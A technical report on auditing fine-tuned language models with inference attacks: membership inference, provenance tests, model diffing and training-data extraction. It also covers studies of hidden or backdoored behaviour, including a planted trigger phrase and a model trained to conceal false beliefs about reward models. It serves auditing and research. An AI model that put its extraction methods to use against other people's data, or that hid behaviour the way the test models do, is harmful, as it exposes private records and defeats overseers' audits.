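# Recovering a Model's Training Data and Objectives Through Black-Box Inference Attacks

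## What an auditor of a fine-tuned model wants to know, and with what access

Black-box inference attacks are methods for working out what data a machine-learning model was trained on by only sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Privacy researchers developed them to show that a model can leak its training records even to someone with no other access. An auditor can use the same methods to study a language model that someone else has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on a smaller, chosen dataset or reward. Whoever fine-tunes the model knows the data and the aim, but customers, regulators and the people whose writing ended up in the dataset usually don't.

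Take a furniture retailer that buys a customer-service model from a contractor. The contractor started from a commercial base model, tuned it, and handed over a web address to which the retailer's chat window now sends customers' messages. According to the contract, the training data consisted of the retailer's own support transcripts with the names taken out. Then the complaints begin. A customer recognises her own delivery dispute in a reply to somebody else. A competitor suspects that the contractor used its help pages. The retailer's staff notice that the model talks people out of refunds rather often. There are five separate things to find out here:

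1. Did the contractor train on this one record, the customer's dispute? Deciding that is *membership inference*.
2. Did the contractor train on this collection, the competitor's help pages? *Dataset inference* pools weak evidence from many records to decide about the whole.
3. What did the training text say? The auditor now has no candidate text to test and has to make the model output it, which is *extraction*.
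4. Which topics or behaviours did the fine-tuning add? The refund habit is one candidate. Another would be a behaviour that appears only when a customer happens to use a certain phrase.
5. What was the *objective*, meaning what did the contractor want the model to do?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. Membership inference gives the auditor no new text, because she must already have a record to test whether it was in the training data. Even if she recovered every transcript, she could not tell whether the contractor wanted faster replies or fewer refunds, because the same transcripts could serve either aim.

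### What fine-tuning leaves behind

The traces that training leaves in a model depend on how the contractor trained it. In supervised fine-tuning, the contractor supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. Training then lowers the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the tokens of each answer, where a token is a word or a piece of one. That sum falls only when the model gives a higher probability to those exact words in that order. The trace is therefore in the wording, and an auditor who has the right text can look for it directly.

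Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, widens this margin:

[log p(better) − log p₀(better)] − [log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)]

Here p₀ is the probability before this stage of training. Only the gap has to grow, so both answers can become less probable during training. A test for suspiciously high probabilities may therefore miss a pair that the contractor used.

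With reinforcement learning, there may be no training answers to recover, because the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The contractor supplies prompts and a scoring rule, and the trace left in the model is mostly a behavioural tendency, like the reluctance about refunds. Much less is known about such traces. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists predicting which memorised material persists between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as an open problem.

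The first three questions depend on memorisation, the storing of training examples closely enough that someone can reproduce or recognise them. Fine-tuning is unusually prone to it. Pretraining covers an enormous quantity of web text, much of it only once or a few times, while a contractor may have a few thousand transcripts and train on them repeatedly. Each pass (an *epoch*) raises the probability of the same tokens again. The transcripts also come late in training, so there is little later data to overwrite what the model learned from them.

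*FictionalQA* (2025) isolates the effect by using invented documents, which no base model can have seen in training. The experimenters fine-tuned models on these documents, then prompted them to produce the last 50 tokens of each. The rate of exact matches was near zero before fine-tuning and stayed there for held-out documents. For the training documents, it rose with the number of epochs until the strongest models could reproduce every ending.

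Stopping fine-tuning at the recommended point does little to prevent memorisation. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) followed models through eight epochs of fine-tuning and found high rates of memorisation in the early ones, before performance on held-out text or on the task itself had peaked, so a contractor who stops at that peak will already have left verbatim text in the model.

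Developers also have good commercial reasons to repeat data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over 200 examples with a single pass over larger sets, using the same number of training updates, and found that repetition worked better. The examples were long chains of reasoning, so the result may not hold for customer-service transcripts. The paper also notes that many recent training pipelines already run supervised fine-tuning for several epochs. The benefit eventually runs out. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the developers of SmolLM2, a small open model, who saw an early plateau when they repeated mathematics data for around ten epochs.

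The risk of memorisation depends on the fine-tuning technique. According to the survey, it is highest when only the model's final layers are trained, and lower with methods that adjust a small set of added or selected weights. A failure to find traces therefore gives the retailer only weak evidence that the contractor did not use the data. Any traces the auditor does find may predate the contractor's work. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined Meditron, a medical language model, before and after fine-tuning, and found that the tuned version still held about 70% of the exact text its predecessor had memorised. If the competitor's help pages were on the public web, the base model could have memorised them years before the contractor started work.

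### Levels of access

The retailer starts with black-box access, which means it can only send prompts and read the text that comes back. An auditor can still roughly estimate the probability of a given answer by sending the same prompt a few hundred times and counting how often that answer recurs. However, she pays for every query and learns almost nothing about rare answers.

Grey-box access also lets an auditor see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, or the logits, the raw scores from which those probabilities are calculated. Interfaces usually report the probabilities as logarithms, called "logprobs". Most membership tests start from such numbers, because a memorised record can have an unusually high probability without appearing in an ordinary conversation.

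Control of the chat template is a different kind of access. The template turns a conversation into the single string that a chat model reads, adding special markers to show where the user's and the model's turns begin. An auditor who writes the string herself can leave out the markers, or stop partway through a suspected training answer to see whether the model finishes it from memory. Some interfaces have allowed a weaker form of this called *prefilling*, in which the caller writes the opening words of the model's reply.

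As with Meditron, the auditor also needs the base model to separate what the contractor added from what was already there. White-box access means having the weights and internal activations. It includes token probabilities and control of the template, since the auditor can run the model on her own machines, but it doesn't automatically include the base model.

The main commercial interfaces have been closing off the middle of this range. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must leave token probabilities out of their requests when the model's reasoning mode is on. According to the same document, reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The rule also covers temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, so an auditor of Astra cannot ask for the single most probable continuation either. Even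 where OpenAI has allowed token probabilities, they have not always been available. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported in spring 2026 that several GPT-5 models returned the probability of the chosen token, but that some of them gave server errors when asked for two or more alternatives.

Anthropic gives less access. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the interface it offers to users of OpenAI's software ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. Anthropic has also removed prefilling from recent models. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that any attempt to prefill returns an error, as it did on Claude Fable 5.

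In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities when 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was working as intended for all 3.x models. Since 18 September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so an auditor who hadn't cannot use them instead. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer interface lacks the fields for requesting token probabilities. For Gemini 4, Google also has developers remove prefilled turns, sampling settings such as temperature, and requests for multiple candidate answers.

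If the retailer's contractor tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, the auditor also faces a deadline. The GPT-6 restriction does not apply to GPT-4.1 because it has no reasoning mode, but OpenAI will shut the model down on 14 January 2027. Its tuned versions will shut down the same day, so the auditor will lose both the tuned model and the base model to compare it with, unless someone negotiates dedicated capacity. OpenAI is also winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs. The auditor will then be unable to tune the same base model on known data to see what traces the training leaves.

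Whoever runs the server for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, decides how much access to give. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, a manual for widely used serving software, lists an option, off by default, that lets callers supply their own chat template. A contractor who runs such a model could grant every level of access described above and has no technical reason to refuse. The retailer should expect text-only access and ask for anything better before signing.

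### How often a test is right

A membership test gives each record a score, and the auditor picks a threshold above which she calls the record a member. Suppose she tries the test on a model whose training data she knows. Five records from that data score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and five comparable records from outside it score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. She sets the threshold at 5.

Four of the five members reach the threshold, so the *true positive rate* is 80%. One of the five non-members, with a score of 7, also reaches it, so the *false positive rate* is 20%. If she raises the threshold to 8, she flags no non-members but catches only two of the five members. The *AUC* summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. The member scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

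A test with an AUC of 0.84 would be close to useless for the retailer, although the figure sounds respectable. If the contractor used 100 of 10,000 old support transcripts, the test at a threshold of 5 would flag 80 of those 100 along with 1,980 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 4% of the flagged records would be real members. An auditor who means to accuse anyone should therefore ask for the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, 1% or under. Likelihood-ratio tests are well regarded because they do comparatively well on this measure.

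A *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce evidence at least this strong if the contractor had used none of this data. Using the same ten scores, suppose the higher-scoring group of five is help pages the competitor published, and the other five are similar pages it wrote but never published. If training had touched neither group, all 252 ways of dividing the scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only 12 of them put the first group ahead in 21 or more of the 25 pairings, so the p-value is 12/252, or about 0.048. This is not the probability that the contractor is innocent, and it means little if the unpublished pages differ from the published ones in style or date.

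More text gives much stronger evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether a later version of Pythia, an open research model, still showed traces of the order in which an earlier version had gone through its training data. With 40,000 samples of 64 tokens each, the test gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶, even though the two versions were 70,000 training steps apart. The evidence was also stronger for larger models. A competitor with a thousand help pages is therefore in a better position than a customer with one dispute, whose complaint will never yield evidence nearly this strong.

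### From theft to audit

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced membership inference in its present form in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked the prediction services that Google and Amazon then sold, where customers uploaded data and received a classifier of unknown design. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target. Because they had chosen the shadow models' training data, they knew which records were members, and could train another model to predict from a classifier's output whether a record had been in that classifier's training set. On models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still 90% against Google's when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. On Texas hospital discharge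 records, accuracy was over 70%.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied extraction to large language models in 2021, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sorted it by signs of memorisation and checked the most suspicious passages against the training data. Hundreds were verbatim copies, some with people's names and contact details. Carlini's team and Shokri's both described their access as black-box, but both relied on probabilities as well as the model's answers. This report classes that as grey-box access, which is mostly unavailable for the newest commercial models. Shokri and colleagues had examined giving out coarser and fewer probabilities as a defence, which hampers auditors as well as attackers.

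An auditor and an attacker send a model the same queries. An insurer who wants to know whether a certain person appears in a hospital's dataset would run the same test as a patient who wants to know whether the hospital used her file without asking. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes this test as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The adversary sees the record and the model and has to guess whether the record was in the training data. The game is a privacy audit when the model's owner plays both parts before release, and an attack when an outsider plays the adversary after release.

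The retailer's auditor is also an outsider, and she has to convince people who would prefer not to believe her. Kong and colleagues show how a model's owner might rebut a claim that a particular record was used in training. The owner produces a log of the training run that replaces every batch containing the record with other data, chosen so that the weights come out almost the same. The log shows that the model could have arisen without the record, which may be enough to raise a doubt, but it does not prove that the record was absent. On two standard sets of small images, they could construct such a log for at least 98.8% and 87.8% of the training records. The method failed for outliers, records unlike the rest of the data, so the customer with the delivery dispute has a better case if her message was unusual. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for a language model, and a contractor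 would need to have kept a full record of training to try the method.

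## Comparing the model with its base to see what changed

To separate what the contractor added from what the base model already did, the auditor gives both models the same input and looks at where they differ. Researchers call this *model diffing*. She has to know which model the contractor started from, and she may not want to rely on the contractor to tell her.

### Identifying the base

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only text output. It works because fine-tuning leaves most of a model's next-word choices unchanged. The auditor picks a few thousand short, random openings, avoiding any that nearly every model would continue the same way, such as "To be or not to". She sends each opening to the contractor's model and the suspected base, and records the first token each returns. The test measures the models'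 similarity as the share of openings for which those tokens match.

She couldn't conclude much from a similarity of 40% alone, because models trained on similar web text often agree anyway. In one collection that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the most similar pair of pre-trained models agreed on 64% of openings. She therefore also measures how often the contractor's model agrees with control models that can't be its parent. The suspected base passes only if it agrees with the contractor's model more often than every control does, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

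Across two collections totaling more than 600 models, with 3,000 openings per model, the test found the parent of 80–90% of the fine-tuned models, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. It could hardly have found many more, because the true parent had the highest similarity in only 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. If the auditor names a single suspect in advance, as she can when the contract specifies a base, nearly all positive results are correct.

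The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of the parents it named were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and under 10% in a more varied collection. Two coding models resemble each other more than either resembles a general-purpose model, so without other coding models among the controls, a shared specialism looks like descent. Sending more openings lowered the share of correct verdicts, because the test began to pick up weaker resemblances unrelated to parentage.

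The test is much less reliable through a chat window. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated it on 770 pairs of models, querying each model in the format its developers recommend, and got an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing. When they sent every model raw text, the AUC was 0.988. The test did worst when the suspected base received plain text and the other model received the same words inside a chat template. When both models received chat templates, the AUC was still only 0.722.

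Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher who suspects copying would, since any good student may have the right answers. *Stemma* selects 40 questions on which the suspected base picks the same wrong option by a clear margin, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom picks that option. The auditor asks the contractor's model each question with the options in four different orders and counts how often it picks the base's wrong option. The method had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. It still worked when the experimenters varied system prompts and sampling settings.

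She needs the logits of the suspected base to choose the questions, which rules out closed models whose developers withhold them. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but a contractor who knew the questions could train the model to answer differently. Finally, the method identifies a model's family rather than the exact member, because it counts a pre-trained model and its chat version as equally correct. That may not matter much, because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activations and identified the fine-tuning topic about equally well with either version as the reference.

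If the auditor can't find the base model, or its developer has retired it, she can still question the fine-tuned model, but she will have trouble telling what is new. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes experiments with an agent, a language model that writes its own prompts and studies the answers. In one test, the experimenters had planted a small change in how a model indents Python code. The agent reported the indentation change when it had access to both versions. When it had access only to the altered one, it reported that the model names all its dogs and cats Barnaby, which may well be true but wasn't the change the experimenters had planted.

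### Amplifying the difference

If the auditor can see token probabilities from both models, she can make the fine-tuned one write text that exaggerates the contractor's changes. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call their version of this method Contrastive Decoding Diffing. They begin by leaving out the chat template, so that the chat model continues raw text instead of answering a question. The continuation may resemble the model's fine-tuning documents.

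The model is given only a minimal opening to continue, either "The", "In", "A", "It" or an empty string. A question about baking would set the topic, but almost anything can follow "The", so even a slight bias from fine-tuning can determine what the model writes. The auditor also doesn't have to guess what the contractor's data was about.

At each step, both models read the text so far, and every possible next token gets a score:

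(1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_base

Here p_ft is the token's probability in the fine-tuned model and p_base its probability in the base. At β = 0 this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. As β rises, the score increasingly favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. A plausibility cut-off, α, limits eligible tokens to those whose p_ft is at least α times the probability of the fine-tuned model's most likely token. The program samples one eligible token, adds it to the text and repeats, up to 300 times.

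Suppose that fine-tuning has raised the probability of "cake" at some point from 0.001 to 0.01, while "the" has slipped from 0.30 to 0.28. Undoing the logarithm turns the score into a weight:

weight = p_ft × (p_ft / p_base)^β

Each unit of β thus multiplies the weight of "cake" by 10 and that of "the" by about 0.93.

| | "cake" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the base | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Probability after fine-tuning (β = 0) | 0.01 | 0.28 |
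| Weight at β = 1 | 0.1 | 0.261 |
| Weight at β = 2 | 1 | 0.244 |

In ordinary sampling, "the" is 28 times as likely as "cake". At β = 1 it is 2.6 times as likely, and at β = 2 "cake" is about four times as likely as "the".

But this leaves out the cut-off. Brzozowski and colleagues use α = 0.1 by default, which excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. If the most likely token is "the", at 0.28, the threshold is 0.028, so "cake", at 0.01, is excluded whatever the value of β. The auditor would have to lower α to about 0.035 to make "cake" eligible.

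She can't just remove the cut-off, though. A junk token whose probability rose from one in a hundred million to one in a million is still extremely unlikely, but after that hundredfold increase, its weight at β = 5 is ten times that of "cake". A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more contains many junk tokens.

The experiments show both dangers. For Gemma-3-1B, a small model, recovery without a cut-off got worse as β rose, but with a cut-off of α = 0.1 it stayed good even at β = 10. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, a strict cut-off of 0.5 removed nearly everything, and recovery was best with no cut-off and β = 2. An auditor has no answer key for choosing the best setting for her model, so she should try several and look for details that recur.

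The experimenters knew what the models had been fine-tuned on, so they could check the results. They used chat models of four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of invented documents: false baking advice, a false account of how a drug called Relyvrio won approval, a bad programming habit, a Kansas referendum with the result reversed, and a fanciful theory of Roman concrete. For each of the 20 combinations, they generated 50 texts, had one language model summarise them, and had another grade the summary from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the summary gave only the rough topic, a 4 meant it included two to four specific planted facts, and a 5 meant it included at least five.

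Sixteen of the 20 combinations averaged 4 or more, and three of the four that fell short involved the 32-billion-parameter model. When the experimenters switched to a different summarising model, all 20 reached 4, so the grades partly depend on the summariser's skill. One text began with "The" and immediately described an advisory committee's 12–0 vote for Relyvrio, one of the planted facts.

For comparison, they ran Minder and colleagues' white-box method, the Activation Difference Lens, which averaged 2.42. It records both models' internal activations on the first few tokens of random web text and averages the difference. It then translates that difference into words, or adds it back to the fine-tuned model to push its writing further in the same direction. Remarkably, the method with less access did better, but the grading scale exaggerates the gap because a summary that only names the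 topic correctly gets a 2. Either method may be enough for an auditor who only wants the topic.

The same experiments suggest how much the base helps. With no base to subtract (β = 0) and no cut-off, Qwen3-32B averaged 3.13, compared with 4.36 at its best setting. With the default cut-off and still no base, the average fell to 1.82. The auditor without a base would therefore have recovered something, provided she didn't filter out the unusual words.

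The recovered texts also included a fictional expert nobody had meant to plant, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking scientist, a neurologist, a software executive, a political analyst and a chemist. Claude models had written the training documents and kept reusing her. For four of the five topics, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and 13.5% to 48% of the recovered texts. Similarly, if the retailer's contract promised real support transcripts and the same implausible customer kept appearing in the recovered texts, the contractor had probably generated at least some of the transcripts.

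How often a name appears in the output, however, is a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data. The name Dr. Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5% of the baking documents but in 49% of the texts recovered from models trained on them. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the generator was involved, but they couldn't confirm it.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the same arithmetic with normal prompts to look for behaviour instead of text. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplifying the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base raised this to one in 30. In a model with a planted trigger phrase, amplification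 made the forbidden output a hundred times more common on prompts without the trigger.

An auditor could look for the retailer's refund problem this way, but she shouldn't report the amplified rate as the real one, because Goodfire itself warns that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is. A follow-up by Pernice and Aranguri, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimates the real rate by mixing the logits of a model with those of a less safe variant. For Qwen 3 4B, this took a thirtieth of the samples plain counting would have needed.

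### Reading the difference off ordinary text

Amplification has an awkward trade-off. A word may be so unlikely that any β strong enough to bring it out also turns the text to gibberish. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the problem by not generating text at all. Both models read the same ordinary web passages, and at every position the program subtracts one set of logits from the other:

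Δ(token) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the base

In the earlier example, Δ would be about 2.3 for "cake" and −0.07 for "the", plus a constant that is the same for all tokens at that position. "Cake" is now among the tokens with the largest increases, even though its probability is still only 1%.

By default the program reads the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages. At each of the 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens with the largest Δ. Then it counts how many lists each token is on and returns the 100 most frequent tokens. A token that fine-tuning pushed up everywhere will be on thousands of lists, while one that rose by accident will be on a few. The method even worked on a model trained for a guessing game never to say the word "smile". The resulting list was full of words like "selfies" and "photos".

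A contractor's data may cover several subjects, and a single list would jumble them. Kocher and colleagues separate them by *non-negative matrix factorisation*. They build a large table, M, with a row for every position and a column for every token. Each cell holds Δ if the token was among the top risers at that position, and zero otherwise. The program then looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

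M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic is present at each position. No entry may be negative, so topics cannot cancel each other out. The auditor must choose the number of topics. For a model fine-tuned on both baking and code comments, one topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of programming words. A third was almost entirely capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents.

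The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained for an auditing game. They had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. The tokens included "chocolate", which matched the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", a programming language that another belief involved.

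That is a good result for so little work, but the experimenters already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would not know that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong, and she might well ignore "math" and "Tech", which Kocher and colleagues also counted as matches. The tokens would give her leads to follow up with questions.

The leads also depend on the text given to the models. Words for colours appeared on multilingual text, which fits a planted belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" appeared on mathematics problems. The retailer's auditor should therefore run the comparison on customers' messages as well as on web pages.

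Some leads will be false. When experimenters mixed general web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often rose too, although the planted subject was unrelated, possibly because earlier training had suppressed such words and the web text brought them back. A retailer who found them on the list might wrongly accuse its contractor of training the model on pornography, when the contractor had only added ordinary web pages.

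All of these logit methods need grey-box access to *both* models. The handful of top probabilities that some interfaces return is not enough, because the words of interest may be far down the ranking. The models must also share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, or the subtraction makes no sense. If the base is open-weight, the auditor can run it herself and needs the contractor's help only with the fine-tuned model. Even then, contrastive decoding requires the contractor's server to accept raw text and return a full set of probabilities after every token, up to 15,000 times for 50 texts of 300 tokens. She can't use these methods on a model tuned through one of the large closed interfaces.

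### Comparing answers alone

An auditor with black-box access to both models can send them the same prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar differences and condensed each group into one sentence, such as "model A gives shorter answers". They used another 500 prompts to check whether each sentence held for new answers.

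Kempf and colleagues tried it on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One of the resulting sentences described the fine-tuned model as giving unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of the 500 new prompts, or about 17, but it matched the right model every time. The summaries also included the fact that the fine-tuned model's answers had become far shorter, which a count confirmed (an average of 68 tokens, down from 496). A list of tokens that had become more likely would not have shown either change as clearly. They also tried a method that looks for the tokens on which two models disagree most, but it found mainly formatting differences.

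The approach failed on a second model, a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The summaries described shorter and poorer answers, and didn't mention gender. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to any of their prompts, so the answers contained no mention of it to summarise.

Better prompts might have helped, and Google DeepMind's agent writes its own. It has ten rounds to prompt both models, examine their answers and test its guesses. It rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model. When the experimenters planted a behaviour that appeared only under a certain condition, the agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. It nearly always did better on subtle changes than an agent that had access to only one model.

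Yet the agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender. It reported instead that the model wrote single plain paragraphs and had stopped mentioning that it was an AI when safety was at stake. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model, which had changed in many ways that were easier to notice than the intended one. That explanation is reasonable, but an auditor would face the same problem, because training will have had side effects on a contractor's model too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that comparisons with the base generally don't isolate the unusual differences an auditor is looking for.

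The retailer has one advantage over the researchers, who had to use general prompts. It can send both models every refund request from years of its own customers' messages.

### Are the test models too easy?

Nearly all these successes come from models fine-tuned on a single subject. The best-known objection, from Minder and colleagues, is that such models are unrealistically easy to interpret. They raised it even though their own method, the Activation Difference Lens, had worked well. Across 33 test models, an agent that could use the lens identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only prompt the models did so in 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

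Their explanation is that the documents in a narrow dataset all have something in common. If every document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by always slightly favoring cake, even when reading about something else, and the method detects this constant bias. To test this, they replaced that component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting unrelated text.

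If that is right, variety in the data should hide the trace, and it does. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers all kinds of subjects, left little or no trace. The unrelated documents sometimes also made the model learn the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

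In *Diff Mining*, Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each one on the planted subject. An agent that saw those tokens also scored higher. But they tested this on only one small model with one subject. Contrastive decoding has done well on models trained on real datasets of reasoning problems, including a mixture of four, which shows that it doesn't depend on invented documents, though those models were trained only on reasoning problems.

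In one sense the objection barely applies to the retailer, because a customer-service model really is narrow. Its transcripts all concern furniture, deliveries and complaints, and a comparison with the base should detect that easily. But the retailer already knows what the transcripts are about. It wants to find a small, unwelcome part of the data that looks much like the rest, such as a few hundred of the competitor's help pages among thousands of transcripts. The model's constant bias towards furniture would be the same with or without those pages.

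Goodfire's medical experiment is the closest to this situation, since the bad advice was only 5% of the data and on the same general subject as the good. Amplification revealed the bad advice, but the experimenters had picked a question known to provoke bad answers and knew what a bad answer would look like. The retailer has similar knowledge about refunds, because its staff have already noticed the problem and can say which conversations to try. It doesn't have this knowledge about the help pages, unless the competitor supplies some of the text.

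## Extracting the fine-tuning text

If the competitor won't supply its help pages, the auditor can try to make the contractor's model write them out. To extract them, she prompts the model, samples its output many times, ranks the outputs by how likely they are to be memorised text, and checks the most promising ones against real documents. Carlini's team used this method on GPT-2, and many later attacks follow the same steps with different prompts. For instance, *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that other researchers found prompts that occasionally make a chat model output memorised text.

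If the auditor has token probabilities, she can rank the outputs by how much more probable each is in the contractor's model than in the base model, since the difference should be large for a passage memorised during fine-tuning. If she has only the text, she can rank passages by how often they recur. Researchers can usually look outputs up in the training data, but she doesn't have it, so checking is the hardest step for her.

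Unlike Contrastive Decoding Diffing, extraction aims to get back the original words.

### Prompting with an empty chat template

The special markers in a chat model's template first appear late in training, along with the examples that teach the model to hold a conversation. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, guessed that prompting a model with the markers alone might make it reproduce those examples. They gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data, only the markers that open a user's turn. The model generated a user message, and often the answer as well.

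They did this a million times and searched for the closest match to each output among the 939,000 examples from OLMo's supervised fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The traditional way is to count the edits needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

In a first batch of 100,000 outputs, hardly any had a string-matching score of 0.9, a common threshold for approximate memorisation. Barbero and colleagues then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted two texts as a match when the similarity of their lists was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples. They conservatively estimated that string matching had undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold.

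One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and working as a training example, but different wrong options. Its string similarity to the training example was 0.699, and its embedding similarity was 0.986. Most people would consider the two the same example, as the embedding similarity suggests.

Other matches are less convincing. In one output, Emily was 54 inches tall last year and has a brother, while in the training example she was 55 inches tall and has a sister, yet that pair also reached 0.95. The difference hardly matters to someone copying a maths dataset. But two customers' complaints about scratched tables could be just as similar, and the retailer needs to know whose complaint the model reproduced. The auditor should still insist on exact matches for names, addresses and order numbers.

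A score of 0.95 is also less impressive than it sounds, because prompts that were less targeted produced high scores too. When Barbero and colleagues prompted the model with only the marker for the start of a text, the closest training example scored 0.857 on average. Adding the marker for a user's turn raised the average to 0.892.

The recovered text included users' questions, although developers usually train a model only on the answers. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. If Q is a question, A its answer and η the size of a training step, then a step that makes A more probable changes log P(Q) by roughly

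η × ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

Each ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. If the two directions partly agree, the product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more probable. Customers tend to put personal details in their own messages, so the retailer can't assume those details are safe just because the contractor trained only on the replies.

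More surprisingly, the method also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and found some of the problems word for word. Many of the training questions were more probable under the trained model than under its base model, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, so memorization by the base model could not fully explain the result. The researchers don't know what caused the increase. If the retailer's contractor used reinforcement learning, an auditor might recover the situations used in training, such as requests for refunds, but not the rule used to score the replies.

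Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the extracted data was useful by fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering, and comparing it with a model trained on the original data. The two models did about equally well on most of eight benchmarks, but on a test of following instructions, the model trained on extracted data scored 0.50 and the other scored 0.66. A similar experiment with extracted reinforcement-learning questions also recovered most of the original performance. These results don't prove that the extracted examples were copies of the training data, since developers often train models successfully on new text generated by another model.

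The attack works only on open models, because the auditor has to control the chat template. A closed interface puts her text inside a user's turn and then opens the model's turn, so she can't have the model write the user's turn. Prefilling, where it is still available, only lets her start the model's reply. Barbero and colleagues think someone might be able to imitate the template's markers in an ordinary message, but they didn't try it. If the contractor's base model is open-weight, control of the template is worth asking for.

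### Recovering the answer to a known question

Sometimes the auditor already has half of each training example. For instance, the retailer has its customers' messages and may wonder whether the contractor rewrote the staff's replies before training on them. If the auditor sends those messages to the model, its replies will rarely match the ones in the training data.

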